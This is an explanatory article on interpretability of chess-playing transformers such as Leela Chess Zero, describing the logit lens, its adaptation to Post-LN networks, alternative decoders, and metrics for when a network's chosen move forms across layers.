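# How a network's chosen answer forms across its layers, and whether an answer fixed early is a heuristic

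## Layers, provisional answers and the two kinds of answer

A deep neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer transforms the numbers produced by the layer before it, and a final step turns the last layer's numbers into the output. In most modern designs, a researcher can also apply this output step to an earlier layer's numbers to get a provisional answer. Doing this after every layer shows where the network's eventual choice first ranked highest and whether another answer displaced it afterwards.

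Chess networks suit this kind of study because the answer is a single move, which a chess engine can check. Programmers have also written chess engines by hand for decades, so researchers know roughly what calculation would look like in a network that had learned to do it. They can therefore ask whether the layer at which an answer forms is a clue to how the network arrived at it.

### How a transformer builds up its answer

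The chess networks described here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. In a language model, the tokens are pieces of words. In Leela Chess Zero, the chess network whose layers researchers have studied most closely, they are the 64 squares of the board, each with a vector of 768 numbers. Every layer reads these vectors and adds to them, and the running set of vectors is called the residual stream.

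A layer updates the residual stream in two steps, called sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each square, it computes how much weight to give every other square, then mixes in information from those squares according to the weights. Units called heads do this in parallel. Leela has 24 heads per layer, 360 in all, and some put most of their weight on the squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could reach. The feed-forward sublayer then processes each square's vector separately.

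Neither sublayer overwrites the vectors. Each adds its result to what is already there, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Write *x* for the input vectors, and *a*<sub>ℓ</sub> and *f*<sub>ℓ</sub> for what the attention and feed-forward sublayers of layer ℓ add. The residual stream after layer *k* is then

*h*<sub>k</sub> = *x* + (*a*<sub>0</sub> + *f*<sub>0</sub>) + (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub>) + … + (*a*<sub>k</sub> + *f*<sub>k</sub>)

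apart from a rescaling that follows every addition in Leela. Leela has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, so the final output comes from *h*<sub>14</sub>.

The output head turns these vectors into an answer. Leela's policy head derives two new vectors for each square, one for the square as a starting point and one for the square as a destination. It multiplies every starting vector with every destination vector, which gives a 64 × 64 grid of scores, one for each conceivable move. Such raw scores are called logits. The head discards the illegal moves, and a function called softmax converts the remaining logits into probabilities that sum to one:

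*p*(move) = exp(logit of the move) / sum of exp(logit) over all legal moves

Three legal moves with logits 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The full set of move probabilities is the network's policy. Leela also has a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

The additive structure makes a middle layer readable. Without residual connections, each layer could encode its results differently, and an output head fitted to the last layer could not interpret the seventh. With them, *h*<sub>7</sub> is the same sum as *h*<sub>14</sub>, stopped earlier. It has the same shape and approximately the same coordinates, so the output head can process it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) rely on this property in their work on Leela, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, and give a second reason why it holds for transformers, which is that information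 about a token tends to stay at that token's position from layer to layer.

The move probabilities obtained this way are called an intermediate policy, and the technique of passing a middle layer's vectors through the network's own output head is called the logit lens. The result can be called a draft answer, but training scores only the final output, so layer 7 was never trained to choose moves itself. Its vectors yield a sensible policy as a by-product of how the network is built.

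### Three chess networks

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. The search explores possible continuations from the current position, guided by the network's policy and value estimates, and the engine plays the move the search visited most. Interpretability researchers remove the search and study the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. They most often use a version called T82. Its developers trained it to match the results of searches run with an earlier Leela model, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024). That paper and Diogo Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) give T82's size as 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million. The original T82 takes in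 the seven preceding positions as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned a variant that needs only the current board, which makes it easier to feed in altered positions.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3 to predict the moves that people actually play, using blitz games from the online chess site Lichess. Like Leela, it treats the 64 squares as tokens, but its input also includes both players' ratings, so it can predict different moves for a beginner and a master in the same position. The largest version, with 79 million parameters, predicts the human's move correctly 57.1% of the time. A confident answer from Maia-3 is therefore a prediction of what someone would play, and the move may well be bad.

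Learning Chess Blindfolded (LCB) is a 12-layer language model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its input is a list of the moves played so far, not a board position. Each move is two tokens, the starting square and the destination square, so the network has to run twice to produce one move, and a provisional answer read from one of its layers is a square rather than a full move. Davis and Sukthankar stress in *Decoding Chess Mastery* that LCB predicts the most likely next token rather than playing to win, and its moves get stronger or weaker with the quality of the game it is continuing. Its predictions are legal moves 97.7% of the time.

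### Ratings, puzzles and the best line

Elo ratings measure chess strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the points, and a player rated 400 points above should take about 91%. Monroe and colleagues put the human range at roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. Ratings earned against different pools of opponents are hard to compare. Jenner and colleagues give the T82 network a Lichess rating of over 2600 without search. Sandmann and colleagues ran it there as a bot that played only other bots and chose its first five moves partly at random, and it reached 2237 at the rapid time control.

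Most experiments use tactical puzzles, positions in which one move wins and every other move is clearly worse. Lichess publishes a large collection drawn from real games. Each puzzle comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. In Jenner and colleagues' running example, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third move, although it is White's second.

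The knight move is a forcing move, meaning a check, capture or direct threat that leaves the opponent few acceptable replies. Quiet moves, such as a retreat or a small improvement in a piece's position, don't have that effect. The knight move is also a sacrifice. Immediately after Black's reply, White appears to have lost a piece for nothing, and only the rook move justifies the loss.

### Heuristic and calculated answers

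A network could find that knight move in two ways. It might respond to surface features of the position, such as the enemy king in the corner, the covered escape square and the rook's ability to reach the edge of the board. An answer produced from such features, without representing what follows from them, is a heuristic answer. Or the network might represent the rook's arrival on h4 somewhere in its layers and give the knight move a high probability because of it. An answer that depends causally on such intermediate results is a calculated answer. In chess, the intermediate results are usually future moves, and using them to choose the present move is called look-ahead.

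The definitions concern what happens inside the network, so the move alone can't show which one applies. Changing the position helps a little. Adding a black knight on g2, where it guards h4, makes the combination fail even though the area around the king looks the same. If the network still gives the sacrifice a high probability, its answer probably didn't depend on what happens on h4. If the probability drops sharply, the result is ambiguous, because the network may have learned the guarding knight as one more feature of the pattern.

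Researchers therefore examine the network itself. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict a chosen fact (say, the square of the third move) from the internal vectors. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the output depends on it, they use ablation, which removes or zeroes one component, or activation patching, which copies vectors from a run on an altered position into a run on the original. If disturbing the vectors on h4 lowers the probability of the knight move to g6, the answer depended on something stored there. Jenner and colleagues used tools like these to find evidence of look-ahead in Leela.

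Even so, the line between the two kinds of answer is not sharp. A network that has learned the g6 sacrifice as a pattern will at first suggest it in positions where it fails. Further training will teach it exceptions, such as the knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check. With enough exceptions, the network has to represent whether the rook can use h4, and an ablation on h4 would damage its answer much as it would damage that of a network that looks ahead. On this objection, the two networks differ in how well they generalize. If no training game had ever shown a piece blocking that checkmate, the pattern-matching network would miss the block, while a network that looks ahead would find it.

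But generality comes in degrees. Suppose training included one case of a bishop blocking a rook's checkmate on h4. The network might learn only about that square, or about rook checkmates anywhere on the same file, or anywhere on the board. It might even generalize to checkmates by bishops, or to traps set for a queen instead of a king. No point on that list separates pattern recognition from look-ahead. A system at the far end would rely on plain search with no complex heuristics, and its success would depend only on how deep the problem was and how much it branched. Human players are not like that, and it would be surprising if any trained network were. Leela is most likely somewhere in the middle.

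The objector can accept all of this and still have a point, because the argument only requires that some part of the spectrum be clearly pattern recognition and give the same experimental results. It doesn't require an exact boundary. A more informative experiment would be to train a network both to choose moves and to announce forced checkmates, but to leave one tactical theme out of the checkmate training only. A network that looks ahead could use its knowledge of the moves to reach the final position and recognise the mate there, whereas one that only matches patterns would have no checkmate examples of that theme to draw on. The result would still depend on how broad the omitted theme was and how much of the network the two tasks shared, so the distinction would remain a matter of degree.

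### Four courses an answer can take

Sandmann and colleagues publish layer-by-layer move probabilities for individual puzzles, and these probabilities develop very differently from puzzle to puzzle. The table gives the probability of the correct move, in per cent, at selected layers of T82. The puzzle names are Lichess identifiers.

| Puzzle | Correct move | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
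|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70v1B | queen takes on e8 | 51 | 65 | 60 | 75 | 54 | 89 |
| 9JvtA | knight to d6 | <1 | <1 | 1 | 2 | 24 | 65 |
| ANklq | queen takes on f1 | 46 | 48 | 52 | 88 | 31 | 6 |
| 62FeU | knight to g3 | <1 | <1 | 20 | 28 | 49 | 88 |

In 70v1B the answer is fixed early. The queen capture ranks top at layer 0 and at nearly every later layer, but a pawn capture overtakes it at layers 3 and 7, so two measures of when the answer forms differ even here. The first-appearance layer, where the final answer first ranks top, is 0. The settling layer, from which the top answer no longer changes, is 8.

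For 9JvtA, the network's top move from layer 4 to layer 13 is a queen capture on a5, and the winning knight check ranks first only in the final output. Recording the top-k candidates, the *k* highest-ranked moves at a layer, would have shown the knight check in second place at layer 13.

In the puzzle ANklq, the correct move is the queen capture, which starts a forced checkmate. It ranks first at every layer from 0 to 13, but the final output favours a quiet queen retreat to c8. The engine Stockfish rates the position after that retreat as lost by nearly five pawns. Sandmann and colleagues call such a case a forgotten puzzle.

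In many cases, the leading answer changes several times across the layers. In 62FeU, the knight check first leads at layer 6, a queen check leads at layers 9 and 10, the knight check leads again at layer 11, a rook move leads at layer 12, and the knight check leads from layer 13 on.

### The inference from timing to method

The inference under test is that, in these histories, an answer fixed in the early layers is a heuristic and an answer that arrives late was calculated. The reasoning is that looking ahead takes steps in order, since the position after the opponent's reply depends on the reply, and a network has only as many steps as it has layers. By layer 0 the network has done a single round of attention, which seems enough to register that a queen can capture something but too little to follow a line of play.

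Published work comes close to this idea. Sandmann and colleagues ask whether solutions that appear in Leela's middle layers might come from shallow heuristics or chance rather than look-ahead. Davis and Sukthankar find that LCB's early layers already favour moves that the final layer ranks highly, and suggest that the last five layers probably serve long-term strategy.

Psychologists studied a similar question in people long before. In 1946, Adriaan de Groot published a study of chess players thinking aloud, which found that masters did not look much further ahead than weaker players but came up with better moves from the start. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed much of this to masters recognizing familiar patterns.

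## Reading a move out of each layer

Leela computes a policy only at the end, so researchers use the logit lens to get one from each earlier layer and find out when the network arrives at a move. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the lens in 2020 for the language model GPT-2 and found that readings from successive layers converge more or less steadily on the token the model finally predicts.

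### The procedure

For a chess network, the logit lens takes five steps:

1. Run the network once on the position and keep a copy of the residual stream after every layer.
2. Take the copy from the layer of interest and apply the final normalization, a rescaling that the network performs just before its output head.
3. Pass the result through the output head to get a logit for each move.
4. Discard the logits of illegal moves.
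5. Apply the softmax to the logits that remain.

None of this involves training. In a language model, the output head is a single unembedding matrix, and there are no illegal moves to discard.

The normalization in step 2 works on each token's vector *v* separately:

LayerNorm(*v*) = *γ* ⊙ (*v* − *μ*) / *σ* + *β*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the entries in *v*, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The network learns *γ* and *β* in training. Once the entries have a standard mean and spread, *γ* multiplies each one by its own scale and *β* adds its own bias.

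Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the lens as a small change to the network's own formula. For a network like GPT-2,

final logits = Head(LayerNorm(*h*<sub>k</sub> + everything the later layers add))

logit lens at layer *k* = Head(LayerNorm(*h*<sub>k</sub>))

A reading from layer 7 is therefore the output the network would produce if every later layer added zero. The network never runs this way, which is one reason to check the readings before trusting them.

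Davis and Sukthankar read LCB by multiplying its cached vectors directly by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for each of the 77 tokens in LCB's vocabulary. Illegal moves are not filtered out, so a reading can favour a square that the piece cannot reach. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, took readings from Maia-3 at 18 points: the input, the stream after each of the two sublayers in all eight layers, and the final output. Reading between sublayers shows whether attention or the feed-forward step changed the leading move. Litman also released the software as an open-source library, chessformer_lens, which runs the logit lens and head ablation on Maia-3.

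### From 64 vectors to a grid of moves

Leela's output head is more elaborate than an unembedding matrix. It first passes each of the 64 square vectors through the same small network, and only then derives the two vectors per square that give the moves their logits. With *s*<sub>i</sub> for the source vector of square *i* and *t*<sub>j</sub> for the target vector of square *j*,

logit(*i* → *j*) = *s*<sub>i</sub> · *t*<sub>j</sub>

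In puzzle 62FeU, a black knight gives check by moving from f5 to g3. Suppose the vectors had two entries instead of 768, with a source vector of (2, 1) for f5 and target vectors of (1, 2) for g3, (1, 1) for h6 and (0, 1) for e7. The knight's moves to those three squares would get logits of 4, 3 and 1. If they were the only legal moves, the softmax would give them probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%.

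Only 38 of the 4,096 scores in the full grid belong to legal moves in 62FeU. Two further branches of the head score promotions, because the player also chooses what the pawn becomes.

This design helps the lens because every vector that contributes to the real output also contributes to the reading. Leela's head uses all 64 vectors, whereas a reading from a language model usually starts from one token's vector. But the head scores each move using only the vectors on its two squares. If a middle layer has stored something relevant to the knight check on h6, the reading for f5–g3 does not include it.

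By the last layer, the network must have brought the information that matters for a move to that move's source and target squares. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) observed this in BT4, another Leela network. The information that most affects a move gathers on those two squares layer by layer. They also found a component in BT4's last layer that marks the target square of the network's preferred move. In 99.2% of the sampled cases where the component was active, it was active on that square. Earlier layers need not have gathered the information this way, so reading a move out of them will miss some of what they hold.

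### Why the simple recipe fails for Leela

The five steps assume that layers only ever add to the residual stream. That is true of GPT-2 and of most current language models, which normalize the input to each sublayer and leave the stream itself alone. This arrangement goes by the name Pre-LN. Write *h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub> for the vectors that enter layer ℓ and *h*′<sub>ℓ</sub> for the vectors between its two sublayers:

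*h*′<sub>ℓ</sub> = *h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + Attention<sub>ℓ</sub>(LayerNorm(*h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub>))

*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *h*′<sub>ℓ</sub> + FeedForward<sub>ℓ</sub>(LayerNorm(*h*′<sub>ℓ</sub>))

Leela uses the older Post-LN arrangement, which normalizes the stream after each addition:

*h*′<sub>ℓ</sub> = LayerNorm(*α* *h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + Attention<sub>ℓ</sub>(*h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub>))

*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> = LayerNorm(*α* *h*′<sub>ℓ</sub> + FeedForward<sub>ℓ</sub>(*h*′<sub>ℓ</sub>))

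The constant *α* gives the existing stream extra weight, which keeps training stable. For a network of *N* layers, *α* is (2*N*)<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 2.34 for Leela's 15 layers. Leela's developers chose Post-LN because it performed better in their comparisons, and there is no Pre-LN version of Leela to study instead.

In a Post-LN network, the output of layer 7 goes through 14 more normalizations before it reaches the output head, two in each of layers 8 to 14. Each normalization multiplies the entries by its own scales *γ*. An entry with a scale of 0.8 at all 14 would shrink to about 4% of its original size relative to an entry whose scale was always 1. The output head was trained on vectors that had been through all of these rescalings. If a researcher applied only the last normalization to *h*<sub>7</sub> and passed the result to the head, the entries would be in the wrong proportions,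 and the resulting moves would partly reflect that mistake.

### The repair

Sandmann and colleagues go back to the idea that the lens sets all later contributions to zero, and apply it inside the Post-LN equations. To read layer *k*, they let the network run normally up to that layer. In every later layer they replace the outputs of both sublayers with zero but leave the normalizations in place, without their biases. For each layer ℓ after *k*, the equations become

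*h*′<sub>ℓ</sub> = *γ*<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>att</sup> ⊙ (*α* *h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub> − *μ*) / *σ*

*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *γ*<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>ff</sup> ⊙ (*α* *h*′<sub>ℓ</sub> − *μ*) / *σ*

and the vectors that emerge from layer 14 go to the policy head, which stays unchanged. The means and standard deviations come from the truncated run itself, not from the full run. Reusing the old values would bring back a trace of the later layers, since their outputs helped to determine them. The constant *α* has no effect here, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. For *k* = 14 there is nothing left to remove, and the reading is the network's actual policy.

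The lens keeps the scales of later normalizations but drops later biases. The final vectors can be written as a sum of what each component contributed. Every term in that sum, including the input and everything written by layer *k* or earlier, is multiplied by the scales of all the normalizations that follow it, so those scales belong to the path from layer *k* to the output. A later bias is a separate term added by a later layer, and the lens is meant to exclude later additions.

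In practice, keeping the later normalization biases makes little difference. Sandmann and colleagues measured the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles that each layer's policy solves, and keeping the biases changed that share by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The set of forgotten puzzles stayed nearly the same.

Whether to keep the normalization biases is less clear in principle than in the measurements. A bias may translate between the coordinates of one layer and the next, and dropping it would then make the reading worse. Or it may encode a general preference, such as one for safe moves, and keeping it would then let a late layer's preference into an early layer's reading. Sandmann and colleagues think that biases probably do both and regard separating the two as an open problem. Setting the later sublayer outputs to zero may not be neutral either. Belrose and colleagues point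 out that if later layers add something far from zero on average, the network may have come to rely on that average as a constant, and removing it gives the output head vectors unlike any it received in training. The 2.7-point comparison covers only the normalization biases, so it doesn't show whether zero is a suitable value for the sublayer outputs.

### Decoders that learn

The untrained logit lens doesn't work for some language models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The usual explanation is that a middle layer can store the same information along different directions from those the output head reads. For example, the head might read the first entry of a vector as support for move A and the second as support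 for move B. If layer 5 stores its support for A in the second entry, and a later layer moves it to the first, the lens will show B as the preferred move at layer 5.

Several methods deal with this by inserting a translation step, and others replace the output head altogether.

| Method | Learned part | What it is fitted to | Suited to finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | – | Where a layer's preferences depart from the output |
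| Tuned lens | A matrix and a bias vector per layer | The network's final probabilities | How early the output becomes predictable |
| Linear shortcut | A matrix per layer | A later layer's vectors | How much later computation a linear map can replace |
| Jacobian lens | A matrix per layer | The average effect of a layer's vectors on the last layer's | Which intermediate results a layer holds |
| Probe | A new small model per layer | Labels chosen by the researcher | Whether a particular fact is present |
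| Early-exit head | An output head per layer | The training task itself | How soon a network built to stop early can stop |

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues applies a matrix *A*<sub>k</sub> and a bias *b*<sub>k</sub> before the usual reading:

tuned lens at layer *k* = Head(LayerNorm(*A*<sub>k</sub> *h*<sub>k</sub> + *b*<sub>k</sub>))

The matrix translates between the two sets of directions, and the bias makes up for what the later layers add on average. Training starts from the identity matrix, so the tuned lens begins as an ordinary logit lens. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's final distribution *p* and the reading *q*. This divergence is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible outputs, and it is zero when *p* and *q* are equal.

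The improvement on language models can be large. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that raw readings from the middle layers were right about 5 to 8% of the time, and that a learned linear lens raised this to between 30 and 36%.

*Jump to Conclusions* (2023) introduces linear shortcuts, which predict a later layer's vector instead of the network's output. Linear regression finds the matrix *A* that minimizes the sum of ‖*A* *h*<sub>k</sub> − *h*<sub>m</sub>‖² over many inputs, where *k* is the earlier layer and *m* is the later one. If *m* is the last layer, the output head can be applied to the predicted vector.

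Sandmann and colleagues reject both methods for Leela because both train the decoder to reproduce the last layer's output. In the forgotten puzzle ANklq, layer 13 gives the winning queen capture 31%, while the final output gives it 6%. Training a tuned lens for layer 13 would push its estimate towards 6%, hiding the disagreement that makes the puzzle interesting.

Language models offer some evidence of this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares lenses on prompts that require the model to work something out without writing it down, and finds that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output instead of showing the intermediate steps. It also introduces the Jacobian lens, which avoids training on the output. This lens measures how a small change to the vectors at layer *k* would change the last layer's vectors, averages this over a thousand texts,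 and uses the resulting matrix *J*<sub>k</sub> as the translation. The logit lens is the special case in which *J*<sub>k</sub> leaves the vectors unchanged. In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying out an unrelated sentence. Readings from successive layers showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". A decoder trained to predict the next word would probably have shown words from the copied sentence instead.

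Still, a tuned lens can show a middle layer disagreeing with the output. Belrose and colleagues used theirs on language models whose prompts contained examples with wrong labels, and in several models a middle layer gave better answers than the output. A matrix can't reproduce everything the remaining layers do, and it is fitted to the average training example, so the disagreement may remain visible in unusual cases. The objection is a good reason not to count forgotten puzzles with a tuned lens, since the count would be too low by an unknown amount, but the lens could serve as a second check. If it also ranked the queen capture first at layer 13, the finding would be stronger, because the lens was trained to match the network's final output.

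Probes carry the opposite risk. A probe trained on the correct solutions of puzzles is not trained to match the network's output, so it might compute the winning move itself from board features still in the residual stream, at a layer where the network has not computed it. Belrose and colleagues mention this as a reason for fitting their lens to the network's output rather than to the correct answers. Probes are better suited to narrower questions, such as whether the vectors contain a future move.

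Early-exit heads save computation by letting a network stop at an early layer when the input is easy. They require a change to the training process, so adding them to Leela would make it a different network. Their readings would also describe layers that had learned to give answers, which Leela's middle layers never learned to do.

### Checking that a reading means something

The most direct check is to play chess with the policy read from each layer. Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament between 16 policies, one from the input and one from each layer. Every pair played 200 standard openings with both colours, first always choosing the top move and then sampling moves from the policy. When each policy played its top move, strength rose with every layer. This is good evidence that the readings carry information on average, since policies read from noise would have been about equally weak.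 The tournament can't show how much information the readings miss, because weak play at layer 8 could mean that the layer ranks moves poorly or that the lens misreads a good ranking.

The tables of move probabilities that Sandmann and colleagues publish also allow a simple comparison with chance. Six of the 38 legal moves in 62FeU are captures, or about 16%. Together they get about 11% of the probability in the reading from the input, before layer 0, and about 90% after layer 0. Most of these captures are bad, but a meaningless reading would be unlikely to concentrate on them so consistently.

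*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found the reverse pattern in language models. In early layers, the logit lens's top tokens were mostly outside the thousand most common. Most of the vocabulary lies outside that group anyway, so the lens was probably failing to decode those layers.

The reading from before layer 0 is a useful baseline. Leela has by then encoded what stands on each square and which squares a piece could in principle reach from it, but no square has received information from another. Any preference in the reading must therefore come from learned tendencies about pieces and squares. In puzzle 9JvtA, the baseline puts 36% on a knight check at f6 and 32% on the winning knight check at d6. After layer 0, the winning move falls to 0.05%. A researcher who recorded the top two candidates from the input onward would find the solution before the network had related any piece to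 another. The legality step also helps the solution appear early, because it removes illegal moves whether or not the layer has encoded the rules.

Another baseline comes from repeating the procedure on an untrained network with Leela's architecture and random weights. For the logit lens, this shows how often the correct move ranks first through the legality step and luck alone. In a position with 38 legal moves, a random pick would find it about 2.6% of the time, and each puzzle yields 16 readings, so the correct move has more than one chance to rank first by luck. The control matters even more for decoders with learned parts, because a probe that succeeds on an untrained network must be working out the answer itself. Sandmann and colleagues include this control for their probes of future moves.

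Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

*H* = − sum of *p*(move) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(move) over all legal moves

A policy's entropy is 0 bits when one move has all the probability and 5 bits when 32 moves share it equally. A lens that recovered nothing might give a nearly flat policy at every early layer. On 10,000 positions from computer games, Sandmann and colleagues found that the median entropy changed little from the input to the output, so the early policies concentrate probability about as much as the late ones. But a lens that misreads a layer can also put most of the probability on one move, so low entropy alone doesn't show that the reading is correct.

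Even when the entropy is stable, the order of the moves is safer to compare across layers than their exact probabilities. In the final output for 62FeU, every move other than the knight check has between 0.2 and 1.4%. At layer 12, many of the same moves have less than 0.05%. A rise from 0.05 to 0.25% over the last two layers would look like a fivefold gain, but nearly all the hopeless moves make a similar gain.

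These checks look only at the readings, but Belrose and colleagues also tested their tuned lens against the model's behaviour. They searched for the directions in a layer's vectors whose removal most changed the lens's reading, then removed them from the model while it ran. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, an open language model, directions that mattered more to the lens generally mattered more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This shows that the lens and the model use similar information, but not that the model reaches the answer the lens displays as an intermediate step.

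### Readable, used and present

In normal operation, Leela never computes a policy at layer 7. Layer 8 receives layer 7's vectors and may use entirely different parts of them than the policy head would. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that information a lens can decode need not play any causal role in the model's prediction. In 70v1B, for example, a pawn capture leads at layer 3. The later layers may have compared that capture with the queen capture that finally won, or they may have used none of the information that put the pawn capture in the lead. Telling these two cases apart requires ablation or activation patching.

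Conversely, later layers may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives an example using function vectors, which a researcher adds to a model's residual stream to make it perform a task, such as naming the capital of a country. In a Llama base model, adding such a vector produced the right capital 88% of the time, but both the logit lens and the tuned lens decoded it in under 6% of cases. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens could decode the answers only in layers 28 to 32. Plausibly, the early layers held something closer to an instruction than an answer, which a lens that decodes answers would miss. Leela's later layers could similarly rely on a fact about a square that the first move never touches, even if a lens that decodes moves doesn't show it.

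This makes an early reading stronger evidence about timing than a late one. If the winning move ranks top at layer 4, and the baselines make luck or habit unlikely, then the information needed to prefer it was available by that layer. If the move first ranks top at layer 13, the network may have computed it there, or the decisive information may have been present much earlier in a form the policy head can't decode. The choice of lens alone can change the apparent timing. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, switching from the raw lens to the tuned lens made the computation under study visible six layers earlier in the same network.

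## Measuring when the leading candidates stop changing

The logit lens, applied to every layer of Leela, gives 15 rankings of the legal moves for each position. To compare thousands of positions, a researcher has to reduce each set of rankings to a few numbers, and two reasonable ways of doing this can place the same decision at opposite ends of the network. Three puzzles from Sandmann and colleagues' published tables show how this happens. The winning move is a queen capture on e8 in puzzle 70v1B, a knight check on g3 in 62FeU and a knight check on d6 in 9JvtA.

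### First appearance and settling

Write top(*k*) for the highest-ranked move at layer *k*, so that Leela's actual choice is top(14). The two simplest measures are

first-appearance layer = smallest *k* with top(*k*) = top(14)

settling layer = smallest *k* with top(*j*) = top(14) for every *j* from *k* to 14

The layer where the final move first takes the lead and the layer where it settles are the same only if the move never loses the lead afterwards. A looser measure of settling is the first layer from which the final move stays in the top two, or the top five.

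| Puzzle | First appearance | Settling | In the top two from | In the top five from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70v1B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 62FeU | 6 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| 9JvtA | 14 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

Sandmann and colleagues present 70v1B as an example of early and consistent lock-in, although a pawn capture on c3 leads at layer 3, by 56% to 41%, and at layer 7, by 53% to 43%. The label still fits in one sense, because the same two moves hold the top two places at every layer from 0 to 13 and only their order changes.

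In 62FeU, the top-ranked move alternates among four captures from layer 0 to layer 5, and it changes ten times in all between layer 0 and the output. But the knight check ranks first or second at every layer from 6 on, and neither first appearance nor settling shows this.

For 9JvtA, both measures give layer 14, but neither shows how the winning move rose through the ranking. It is fifth at layer 12, with 1.7%, and second at layer 13. A move that jumped from a low rank to first in the last layer would get the same score.

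First appearance doesn't account for later layers, so a move that leads for one layer by accident counts as much as one that leads for ten. Settling depends only on the last change, so if a move mostly leads for seven layers and then narrowly loses the lead at layer 7, those earlier layers don't count. Researchers should therefore report both measures. The gap between them (eight layers in 70v1B, seven in 62FeU) shows how long the answer remained unsettled.

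Papers use different names for these measures, and some are misleading. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) uses "saturation event" for what this report calls the settling layer. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) divides the settling layer by the number of the last layer, so that networks of different depths can be compared, and treats 0.75 or more as late. On that scale, 70v1B settles at 0.57 and 62FeU at 0.93. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of a 12-layer language model, the "first lock-in" column gives the layer at which a token first ranks top, even if it doesn't stay there.

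Papers also differ in which answer they track. *Darkness Visible* tracks the correct next token, whereas the definitions above track the network's own final choice. In the forgotten puzzle ANklq, the correct move first appears at layer 0, but Leela chooses a losing retreat, whose settling layer is 14.

### Comparing the top few moves

Precision at *k*, or P@*k*, measures how far a layer's shortlist overlaps with the final one:

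P@*k* = number of moves in both the layer's top *k* and the final top *k* / *k*

It treats all places on the shortlist as equally important. Davis and Sukthankar wanted a measure that allows for several good moves in one position, so they added magnitude precision at *k*, or MP@*k*, which weights the moves by their final probability:

MP@*k* = total final probability of the layer's top *k* moves / total final probability of the final top *k* moves

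At layer 3 of 70v1B, the top two are the pawn capture and the queen capture. In the final output, the queen capture has 88.91%, the pawn capture has 0.28%, and second place goes to a queen move to c4 with 0.45%. This gives

MP@1 = 0.28 / 88.91 ≈ 0.003

MP@2 = (0.28 + 88.91) / (88.91 + 0.45) ≈ 0.998

P@2 = 1/2

Layer 3 therefore looks almost entirely wrong, almost perfect or half right, depending on the metric. MP@1 is tiny because the layer's top-ranked move has almost no probability in the final output. MP@2 is nearly 1 because the move the network finally chooses is one of the layer's top two. P@2 drops by half because of a queen move that isn't a serious candidate.

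The next table adds other layers for the same puzzle. The last column shows each layer's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final policy (explained below), which is 0 if the two policies are identical and 1 if they have no moves in common.

| Layer | Leading move | MP@1 | P@2 | MP@2 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | queen takes e8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.22 |
| 2 | queen takes e8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.08 |
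| 3 | pawn takes c3 | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.36 |
| 7 | pawn takes c3 | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.33 |
| 8 | queen takes e8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.21 |
| 13 | queen takes e8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.21 |

P@2 and MP@2 don't show either change of lead, and MP@1 doesn't show that the same two moves were the leading candidates throughout. Top-1 and top-*k* figures should therefore be reported together.

A larger *k* makes plain precision worse here. At layer 13 of 70v1B, P@5 is only 0.2 because four of the final top five moves have probabilities below 0.5%, but MP@5 is 0.995.

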